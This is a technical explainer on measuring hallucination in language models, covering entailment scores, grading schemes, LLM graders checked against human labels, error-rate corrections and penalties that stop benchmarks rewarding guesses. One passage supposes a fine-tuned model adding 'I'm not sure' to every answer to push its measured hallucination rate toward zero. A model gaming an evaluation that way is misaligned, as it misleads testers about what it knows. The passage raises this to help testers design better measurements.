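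3. The score for each direction is *D* = *P*(entailment) + 0.3 × *P*(neutral).
4. The final score is 0.85 × *D*(reference → answer) + 0.15 × *D*(answer → reference), which lies between 0 and 1.

They chose the two weights, 0.3 and 0.85, on 1,000 of the answers and tested on the other 7,827. Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of pairs, drawn from classes of different rank, in which the more correct answer gets the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. CAP reached 77.7%. The best existing score they tried was COMET, a trained translation metric, at 61.1%. ROUGE-L reached 55.4% and BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation, 51.6%. They did not try a language-model grader, the obvious alternative.

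CAP does much worse on additions, and the formula shows why. "Gödel was born in Brno in 1906" implies the reference, but the reference does not imply the year. With an ideal entailment model, the score is 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405. Changing the year to 1908 leaves the score the same, unless the entailment model happens to have learned Gödel's birth year. In the test, the AUC (another name for AUROC, here out of 100) was 69.5 for telling true additions from false ones and 92.6 for telling equivalent answers from invalid ones.

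A partial answer follows from the reference, so its ideal score is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.895. This is more than twice the ideal score of a complete answer with a true addition. CAP put these two classes in the intended order only 16.3% of the time. A different but equally correct answer gets 0.3, because it neither follows from the reference nor implies it. CAP is therefore a poor choice when models pad their answers or when questions have several right answers.

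The 77.7% also comes from answers that a machine wrote to fit the definitions, in roughly equal numbers for each class. Real answers fit those definitions less neatly, but the average CAP scores on the three models' own responses still mostly followed the intended order, with 2 to 6 of the 25 pairs of classes reversed.

### Answers at the wrong level of detail

A model asked when Gödel was born may say "1906" or "28 April 1906". Both are true, and the grade should depend on how much detail the question requires. The simplest solution is to specify that in the question, as SimpleQA does by asking "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". Some reference dates were still more or less precise than the question required, and *SimpleQA Verified* corrected them.

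Testers who can't rewrite the questions can add reference answers. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) had a language model write coarser and coarser versions of the original reference, stopping before trivial ones such as "a person" for the author of a book. For Gödel's birthplace, the levels might be "Brno", "Moravia" and "Austria-Hungary", so "Austria-Hungary" would count as accurate but less informative than "Brno". In one prompt, they also told models to choose a level of detail that fit their uncertainty, which lets a model give a less specific answer instead of guessing or abstaining.

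*Granuscore* (2026) introduces a reference-free measure of how specific an answer is. Such a measure could show that fine-tuning has made a model vaguer, but a very specific answer can still be false.

### Hedged wrong answers

Like Kim and colleagues, Alansari and Luqman do not count a hedged wrong answer, such as "Vienna, but I'm not sure", as a hallucination. They classify both it and "I don't know" as errors instead. Not every softening phrase counts as a hedge, and an answer that includes "many people believe" is still a hallucination under their rules. Alansari and colleagues report that two annotators applied the distinction consistently, with a kappa of at least 0.94 on every model's responses.

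There is a good case for treating hedged errors more leniently, since a reader who has been warned can check the answer. But if hedged errors don't count as hallucinations, a model that learned in fine-tuning to add "I'm not sure" to every answer could bring its hallucination rate close to zero without knowing anything more. A comparison of a model before and after training should therefore count hedged and unhedged errors separately. It should also report how often correct answers are hedged, because a warning on every answer doesn't help the reader.

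### When to split an answer into claims

A single grade is not enough when some important parts of an answer are true and others are false. "Paris and Cairo", as an answer to the question about three European cities, is both incomplete and partly wrong, but Yotkova and colleagues allow only one label per answer, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Graders can instead split the answer into claims and check each one. In a list, each item is a claim. A paragraph almost always needs splitting, because it contains many statements that a short reference does not cover. For a question about a single fact, it is usually enough to grade that fact and note whether anything the model added is false, because splitting takes more work and adds another source of error.

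### The Gödel answers under each scheme

The table grades the seven earlier answers about Gödel's birthplace, plus the vaguer "Austria-Hungary". The reference is still "Brno".

| Answer | SimpleQA (three grades) | AA-Omniscience (four grades) | Yotkova and colleagues (eight classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brno | Correct | Correct | Exact |
| Brünn | Correct | Correct | Equivalent |
| Brno, Austria-Hungary | Correct | Correct or partially correct | Overinclusive-valid |
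| Brno, in 1908 | Correct, if the grader relies on the reference | Correct or partially correct | Overinclusive-invalid |
| Austria-Hungary | Incorrect or not attempted | Partially correct | Partial |
| Vienna | Incorrect | Incorrect | Invalid |
| not Brno | Incorrect | Incorrect | Contradictory |
| I don't know | Not attempted | Not attempted | No suitable class |

With three grades, the false year is likely to pass as correct. "Austria-Hungary" is true, but the grader will count it as either an error or an abstention, depending on whether it follows the "Malia" example or the written definition.

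With four grades, "Austria-Hungary" can be marked partially correct, which suits it better. But the instructions give the same grade to answers with more detail than the reference, while one of their examples marks an acronym with its full name as correct. "Brno, Austria-Hungary" could therefore be graded correct or partially correct, and so could the answer with the false year.

Only the eight classes separate the true addition from the false one, provided the grader can check the year. Their main gap is that they have no class for abstentions, so a grader would probably put "I don't know" under "invalid" with "Vienna", which repeats the worst fault of exact match. They also don't record whether the model hedged. A tester can fix both problems by adding a class for abstentions and a separate mark for hedges. A tester can easily merge detailed grades into broader ones later, but would have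 to regrade all the answers marked simply "correct" to find the false years among them.

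## Choosing a grader and checking it against people

Whichever grades a tester settles on, a string rule, an entailment model, a language model or a person has to assign them.

| Grader | Cost | Same grades on a second run? | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| String rule | Almost none | Yes | Rejects correct answers in other words, accepts denials, misses unusual abstentions |
| Entailment model | Low, and it can run on the tester's own computer | Yes, with a fixed version and threshold | Flags true additions as unsupported |
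| Language model | One model call for each answer | Usually | Depends heavily on the criterion in its prompt |
| Person | High | Mostly | Overlooks false details, varies on unclear cases |

For short answers, a language model can come close to human grading for much less money. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) labelled 240 randomly chosen replies from small open models as correct, wrong or abstention, without knowing which model wrote each one. The main grader, Qwen3-30B, agreed with the final labels on 97.1% of replies, and a second language model agreed on 95.4%. A string rule that looked for the reference answer and phrases such as "I don't know" agreed on 83.8%. Because the final labels also drew on a second rater that was a language model, they may have slightly favoured the language-model graders.

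### Repeating the same grade

A language-model grader may grade the same answer differently on a second run. To reduce this variation, testers usually set the grader's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of flipped verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) held the version and temperature fixed for four graders. Verdicts still varied on 0.13% of items for a Claude Haiku model and on 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

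A grader's consistency also depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that repeated runs at temperature zero gave nearly identical marks on structured questions, but only about 10% of essay marks were identical. Comparing a short answer with a reference is more like marking a structured question, so a tester can expect fairly stable grades but should still measure their stability.

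Averaging repeated runs of a grader makes its score more precise but does not correct errors that it makes every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that graders were consistent with themselves but wrong in a direction that differed from one grader to another. Finding such errors requires comparing the grader's scores with people's.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest comparison is the percentage of answers on which the grader and a person agree, but this can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 90% of answers are correct, a grader that calls every answer correct agrees with people 90% of the time but detects no errors.

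*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of answers on which the two agree. The chance share, *p*ₑ, is how often they would agree if each kept its overall rates of "hallucinated" and "correct" labels but assigned them independently. In the example, *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as *p*ₒ, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

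A grader that flags too many answers as hallucinations can have the same kappa as one that flags too few, so a tester also needs to count false positives (correct answers flagged) and false negatives (hallucinations missed).

### Nine hundred answers and two criteria

Valjakka and colleagues tested how much a grader's errors depend on the criterion it applies. They drew 300 questions, about 100 each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, each answered every question.

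One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, first comparing each answer with the reference, then searching public sources if the reference did not settle a specific claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed on 271, for a kappa of 0.808. Kappa was highest on HotpotQA, at 0.832, and lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.690. The first person's labels were the standard for all the graders.

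Seven language models then graded the answers with different prompts. The faithfulness prompt stated the reference-faithfulness criterion and told the grader not to use outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt stated the other criterion, with a rule that information absent from the reference is not the same as information the reference contradicts. These are the results for Mistral's 300 answers, of which 153 contained hallucinations according to the human labels:

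| Grader | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | False positives / false negatives | Kappa, factual-correctness prompt | False positives / false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 144 / 0 | 0.619 | 40 / 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 117 / 2 | 0.626 | 32 / 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 | 72 / 19 | 0.601 | 23 / 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 28 / 18 | 0.706 | 24 / 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.378 | 60 / 33 | 0.496 | 15 / 61 |
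| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.213 | 89 / 28 | 0.428 | 34 / 52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.278 | 65 / 43 | 0.218 | 2 / 117 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all but three of the 300 answers. It agreed with the human labels 52% of the time, but 51% agreement was expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.021. The new criterion raised kappa to 0.619. GPT-5.4 had not necessarily made mistakes under the first prompt, because its task was different from the human annotator's. Many of the answers probably did contain claims that a reference of a few words could not support.

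Claude Opus 4.7's kappa barely changed, rising from 0.693 to 0.706 on Mistral's answers, from 0.712 to 0.764 on Llama's and from 0.740 to 0.764 on Gemma's. The model apparently accepted true additions even when the prompt told it not to, which suited this test but would be a fault in one where the answer must stay within the reference. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two models responded so differently to the same instructions.

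Llama 3 8B made the opposite error, missing 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations with the factual-correctness prompt. Like all the other graders, it had passed a preliminary check of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition and one with a false addition. A grader that understands the instructions well enough to pass a few simple cases may still fail to apply them to real answers.

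Nearly all of the entailment model's errors were correct answers flagged as hallucinations. Valjakka and colleagues gave it the reference as the premise and the model's answer as the hypothesis, and counted the answer as a hallucination if the probability of entailment was below 0.5. Across the three models, it flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers and missed 6 of the 401 hallucinations. Kappa was between 0.025 and 0.053. Lowering the threshold to 0.01, the best value in hindsight, raised kappa only to between 0.217 and 0.395. Like the entailment-based score CAP, the entailment model cannot reliably tell a true addition from a false one at any threshold.

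ROUGE-L, with a threshold tuned on other answers from the same model, mostly erred by missing hallucinations. It missed 81 of Mistral's hallucinations and flagged 12 correct answers. The tuned thresholds were only about 0.03 to 0.07, so an answer could pass with little overlap with the reference.

### Was it the criterion or the longer prompt?

The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and had a step-by-step decision tree, which might have helped by itself. To separate the two explanations, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual-correctness prompt. GPT-5-mini then graded all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

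| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | κ = 0.409 | κ = 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | κ = 0.714 | κ = 0.739 |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness raised kappa by 0.305 with short prompts and by 0.434 with structured ones. Adding structure to the factual-correctness prompt raised kappa by only 0.025, and adding it to the faithfulness prompt lowered kappa. The short factual-correctness prompt needed little more than an instruction not to count true information as a hallucination just because it is absent from the reference.

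In another check, the researchers removed the additional material from a set of answers and regraded them with the faithfulness prompt. The grader flagged 23.2% of the correct answers, down from 52.9%. The additions therefore caused many of the false positives, though evidently not all.

In this experiment, GPT-5-mini also graded Llama's answers a second time with the same factual-correctness prompt. Its errors fell from 36 to 28 and its kappa rose from 0.756 to 0.811. This change was larger than the one from adding structure to the prompt, so a small difference in kappa between two prompts may be due to chance.

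The exact figures may not carry over to other tests, because all the questions were in English and the answers came from three small models. A length limit also cut off 258 of the 900 answers. GPT-5-mini's kappa with the factual-correctness prompt was 0.80 on complete answers and 0.53 on those cut off, while the second person's fell only from 0.83 to 0.75. The three best graders also did worse on long answers that were complete, disagreeing with the main annotator on 18–19% of those with 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) or more, compared with 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens.

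The human labels used as the standard rest on one person's judgment. Valjakka and colleagues did not replace them with a consensus or record how often the annotators looked things up. Some of the graders' apparent errors may therefore be the annotators' mistakes, particularly in long answers with many details to check. But human error could hardly explain a change as large as GPT-5.4's between the two prompts, because the human labels were the same for both.

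### Errors that differ between models

A biased grader might seem harmless in a comparison, on the assumption that it treats both models alike. The same data show otherwise. These are the hallucination rates as a share of all 300 answers from each model, calculated from Valjakka and colleagues' counts:

| Labels from | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Mistral minus Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38.0% | 44.7% | 51.0% | 6.3 points |
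| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 79.3% | 81.0% | 99.0% | 18.0 points |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 37.7% | 47.0% | 58.7% | 11.7 points |

The faithfulness prompt nearly tripled the gap between Mistral and Llama but shrank the gap between Llama and Gemma from 6.7 points to 1.7. Even with the better prompt, the gap between Mistral and Llama was almost twice as large as in the human labels, because GPT-5.4 flagged 27.2% of Mistral's correct answers but only 12.0% of Llama's.

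When Llama 3 8B graded the answers with the factual-correctness prompt, it reversed the order of the two models. It found hallucinations in 20.7% of its own answers and 12.7% of Mistral's, because it missed more of Mistral's hallucinations.

Answer length may be part of the explanation, since Mistral's answers were longer and every grader disagreed with the main annotator more on longer answers. This is a particular concern for fine-tuning. If training makes answers shorter, a grader may wrongly flag fewer correct ones, which would lower the measured hallucination rate even if the model is wrong just as often.

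### Correcting the observed rate

A tester who knows how often a grader makes each kind of error can estimate the true hallucination rate. The *true-positive rate* is the share of hallucinated answers that the grader flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of correct answers that it flags. The observed rate combines the two:

observed rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

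Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders.

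With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 136 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers (88.9%) and 40 of the 147 correct ones (27.2%). The observed rate was 58.7%, so the corrected rate is

(58.7 − 27.2) / (88.9 − 27.2) = 31.5 / 61.7 ≈ 51%

This matches the human figure exactly, but only because both error rates come from the same 300 answers. In a real evaluation, people would label a sample to estimate the error rates and the grader would label thousands of other answers, so the correction would be approximate.

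### When the two rates are close

The formula becomes unreliable when the grader flags correct answers almost as often as hallucinated ones. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153 of Mistral's hallucinated answers and 144 of the 147 correct ones (98.0%). The denominator is then only 0.02, so a small error in either rate greatly changes the corrected hallucination rate. That rate is 51% here, but it would have been 27% if a labelled sample had put the false-positive rate at 145 in 147, and 63% at 143 in 147. At 146 in 147, it would have been negative.

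If the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the correction gives no answer, because the observed rate is the same whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a related failure in which a grader flagged nothing in a batch of conversations that contained faults. No correction could recover the true rate from those grades.

The formula for the uncertainty shows the same weakness. For a very large test set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

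[*r*² × *T*(1 − *T*) / *m*₁ + (1 − *r*)² × *F*(1 − *F*) / *m*₀] / (*T* − *F*)²

where *r* is the corrected rate, *T* and *F* are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers in the labelled sample. Halving the difference between *T* and *F* multiplies the variance by about four.

If people labeled 100 hallucinated and 100 correct answers from each model, and GPT-5.4 had the same error rates as it did under the better prompt, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±9 points for Mistral's corrected rate and ±6 points for Llama's. The interval for the gap between them would be about ±10 points, too wide to distinguish a true gap of 6.3 points from zero.

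Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labelled answers are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. This case is unusually easy because the model's corrected accuracy is 0%, so the interval can extend only upwards. Testers should calculate how many labels they need from their grader's error rates instead of treating 200 as a standard.

Sometimes it is better to estimate the hallucination rate from the human labels alone, without a grader. Lee and colleagues calculated when, assuming that the grader can label an unlimited number of further answers. If a grader is equally accurate on correct and hallucinated answers, it must be right at least 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from the human labels alone, and more often than that when hallucinations are rare or very common. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 with the factual-correctness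 prompt would be worth using on Llama's answers but not on Mistral's.

### Why each model needs its own labelled sample

Labelling one sample and using its error rates for every model would save a lot of labelling. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of hallucinations differs between the labelled sample and the test set, as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same. However, those rates may differ from one model to another.

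In Valjakka and colleagues' data, the grader's error rates on Llama's answers do not carry over to Mistral's. Using them to correct Mistral's observed 58.7% would give 59.6%. This would widen the gap between the models from 11.7 points to 14.9, further from the 6.3 points found with human labels.

It follows from the formula that shared rates cannot repair a comparison. When both models have the same error rates, the false-positive rate cancels out of the difference:

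corrected gap = observed gap / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For any imperfect grader that does better than chance, the divisor is between 0 and 1. Using shared rates therefore enlarges the gap but keeps its direction, even if the observed direction is wrong.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones: the difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

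Separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval for the gap then ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the grader to adjust them:

estimate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (grader's rate on the test set − grader's rate on the labelled sample)

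PPI++ sets the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is poor, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels, so it does not reach extreme values as the other correction does. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. It also needs human labels for each model, which should come from a random sample of the answers. If a tester deliberately labels additional answers because they look suspicious, the estimate will be biased.

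On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart and the grader's error rates looked similar for both. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. The lack of a clear difference in error rates does not by itself justify sharing them, especially when the models' accuracies are close.

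### Abstentions that graders miss

A grader that mistakes an abstention for an answer will usually mark it wrong. Moon's string rule counted a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "not sure" or "unable to answer", so it would miss a reply that discusses the question for a sentence and then declines. Two scores for one version of the open model OLMo 3 differed by 0.309 on a scale where a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3. Whether this rule or a language model identified abstentions accounted for 0.273 of that difference.

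Another approach compares a response with labelled examples. In *FATHOMS-RAG*, Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025) convert each response into a numerical representation of its meaning and give it the label of the nearest example, either "statement" or "abstention". This method doesn't need a fixed list of phrases, but it may label an abstention as a statement if it is unlike any of the examples. They then count any statement that lacks part of the expected answer as a hallucination, so an answer that names only red and green as additive primary colours would count as one, although it is merely incomplete.

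Language-model graders vary in how well they recognize abstentions. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), the grader matched human labels on about 96% of 300 responses. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was 88% accurate on a hand-labelled sample. That grader's task was also broader, since a response counted as an abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty, pointed out a false assumption in the question or answered only part of it.

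A grader's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on abstentions. If 5% of a model's responses are abstentions, a grader that misses every one can still be 95% accurate. The same grader will do much worse on a fine-tuned model that abstains often. Suppose training raises a model's abstention rate from 5% to 50%, and a grader marks 12% of abstentions as wrong answers. This adds 0.6 points to the original model's error rate and 6 points to the fine-tuned model's, so the measured improvement would be too small.

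### A checking procedure

1. Write down the criterion before looking at any grades. It should cover true additions, false additions, incomplete answers, hedged errors, abstentions and answers cut off by a length limit. Give the people and the grader the same criterion, because two annotators who both apply reference faithfulness can agree perfectly without measuring factual correctness.

2. Have two people label a sample independently. Draw the same questions for every model, and hide the model's name and the grader's verdict. Report the percentage agreement and kappa before settling the disagreements. A language model can serve as an extra rater, as in Moon's study, but it may share the grader's blind spots. If the two people often disagree, the criterion needs work before anyone tests a grader against it.

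3. Report the true-positive and false-positive rates separately for each model, with the counts behind them and confidence intervals. Keep any answers used to improve the grader's prompt out of this sample, since the prompt will probably do better on them than on new ones. If the rates are close together or differ clearly between models, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim, not choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result. A paired significance test on the grader's labels will not solve the problem, because it treats those labels as correct.

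4. Test unusual abstentions on purpose. Examples for the question about Gödel's birthplace might be "My sources don't cover his early life", "It was either Brno or Vienna, but I can't say which" and an empty response. Include abstentions from the fine-tuned model, because training may have taught it a wording that the original model never used. Report the share of abstentions that the grader misses as a separate figure for each model.

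5. Fix the grader's exact version, prompt and temperature, and save every grade. Grade all the models' answers in the same period, and grade a sample twice to measure how many verdicts change. If the provider withdraws that version, run the replacement on the human-labelled sample, estimate its error rates afresh and regrade the old answers before comparing them with new ones.

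## Scoring wrong answers against abstentions

After checking the grader, a tester has counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each model. To rank the models, the tester must also decide how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. Accuracy, the share of all questions a model answers correctly, treats the two as equally bad.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right if it guesses where Gödel was born. When only accuracy counts, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy, and it would be even if the chance were 1%. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

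They also measured how much accuracy a model can gain by guessing. They ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, once with the plain questions and once with an instruction to guess when unsure.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, instructed to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
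| o4-mini, instructed to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With plain questions, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is 1.6 points more accurate, although the model itself did not change between the two runs. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered about 62% more of the questions, and fewer than one in ten of these extra answers was right. The lead of o4-mini on plain questions therefore came from guessing rather than greater knowledge.

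### The break-even point

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which means *p* > (1 − *p*)*L*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so a model should answer only when *p* is above the threshold

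*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average score for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The penalty for a wrong answer is the number of correct answers needed to make up for it. Testers can probably choose this number most easily by asking the people who will use the system how many correct answers would make up for one wrong one.

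Kalai and colleagues also describe the same incentive as a reward for abstaining, with 1 point for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*), which is −*L*. The two versions rank models identically on the same answers, but the numbers differ, so a published score should come with its scale. OpenAI's 2025 preprint, an earlier version of this work, mistakenly pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, when its formula gives 3.

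Examiners have long used such penalties. According to the preprint, India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests have deducted marks for wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks.

Even a small penalty can reverse a ranking. In the plain test, GPT-5-mini's score is 16.0 − 20.8*L* and o4-mini's is 20.6 − 76.8*L*, in percentage points. The two are equal when the penalty *L* is about 0.08, and GPT-5-mini scores higher at any larger penalty.

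### Why models are left with questions to guess at

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves models unable to answer some questions and that common evaluations then reward them for guessing. In their theory of pretraining, they compare writing statements with a yes-or-no task in which the model judges whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements in the task are valid ones of the kind found in the training text, and half are randomly chosen errors.

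A tester can use any language model for the task by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the task. If an error wrongly passes as valid, the model must write it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is at least twice its share of the task. A similar argument covers valid statements that fall below the cut-off. Together they give

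error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the yes-or-no task − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training data give to statements above the cut-off. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small. For a birthday, |*V*|/|*E*| is also small because there are 364 wrong dates. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, no pattern separates the right date from the wrong ones. A model will do badly at the yes-or-no task for such dates, so it will also make errors when it writes them.

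Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but developers choose their data, methods and final models partly by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades conversations on a ten-point scale. Its instructions reserve 3 or 4 points for responses that do not help the user and allow 5 or 6 for fair responses with factual errors or hallucinations, so an admission of ignorance could score below a hallucination.

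This is why they doubt that more hallucination benchmarks would solve the problem. A method that halves a model's errors but also loses some correct answers will lower most of the scores that developers publish. They propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored instead.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Under an *open rubric*, the prompt includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. If a wrong answer loses one point, for example, the prompt might include that penalty and an instruction to abstain when the model is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty, the prompt includes an instruction to make a best guess. Under a *closed rubric*, the prompt omits the scoring rules, as in nearly all benchmarks.

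The case for stating the penalty for wrong answers is that the right penalty depends on the use. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they do not assign numbers. If the prompt doesn't state the confidence threshold for answering, no single level of caution suits every user. If it does, one model can do well at every threshold by answering more or fewer questions, and the tester can check whether it adjusts.

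Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and a simple method of reducing hallucinations:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers are consistent.
3. If they are, it gives its first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

They compared this consistency check with the average of the two original answers, using each model's default settings. A score of 1 would mean every answer was correct.

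| Model | Closed rubric, *L* = 0 (accuracy) | Closed rubric, *L* = 1 | Open rubric, *L* = 0 | Open rubric, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
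| with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Under the closed rubric, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. Gemini's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, while its score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.43 to 0.52. That score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so Gemini's wrong answers must have fallen from 28% of all questions to 9%. The check removed about 19 wrong answers for every 10 correct ones it lost, so it raises Gemini's score whenever the penalty is above about 0.5. For the other three models, the same calculation puts this threshold between 0.2 and 0.4.

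Under the open rubric, the check raised every model's score at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. At the fourth penalty tested, 0, the prompt forbade abstaining, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model chose the better of its two answers. This also raised every model's score, but only by 0.01 or 0.02, and a small gain would be expected from a second attempt and a chance to choose.

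The closed-rubric scores at a penalty of 1 also show that the penalty favoured the check even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty in the prompt also made the models better at deciding when to answer. Without the check, stating the penalty raised Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22. This gain was slightly larger than the 0.19 Grok gained from the check under the closed rubric, and it required no additional model calls.

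However, the models did not adjust enough. They abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

### Users who state no penalty

Kalai and colleagues grant that closed rubrics resemble real use more closely, since people rarely give a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty and still guess confidently in ordinary conversation. A high open-rubric score would then be weak evidence of the quality of the answers most users receive. Kalai and colleagues add that a closed test with a suitable penalty for each question could measure whether a model can judge on its own how serious an error would be, although setting those penalties would be difficult.

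How much this objection matters depends on who controls the prompt. A company that builds a help desk can state the penalty in the instructions sent with every question, so an open-rubric test with those instructions is realistic. For a general chatbot, the tester should leave the prompt as users would write it and apply the penalties only when scoring. Running both versions shows whether a model scores poorly because it cannot recognize its doubtful answers or because it gives them anyway unless told not to.

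### How AA-Omniscience scores abstentions

AA-Omniscience comes close to an open rubric. Jackson and colleagues instruct each model to answer only if it is confident, and add that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. With *c* correct answers, *m* partially correct answers, *w* wrong answers and *a* abstentions, the benchmark's main score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *w*) / (*c* + *m* + *w* + *a*)

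This is a penalty of 1, so answering pays when the chance of being right is above 50%. The index runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as correct ones. The benchmark's hallucination rate is

hallucination rate = *w* / (*m* + *w* + *a*)

Because the denominator leaves out correct answers, this is not the share of a model's answers that are wrong.

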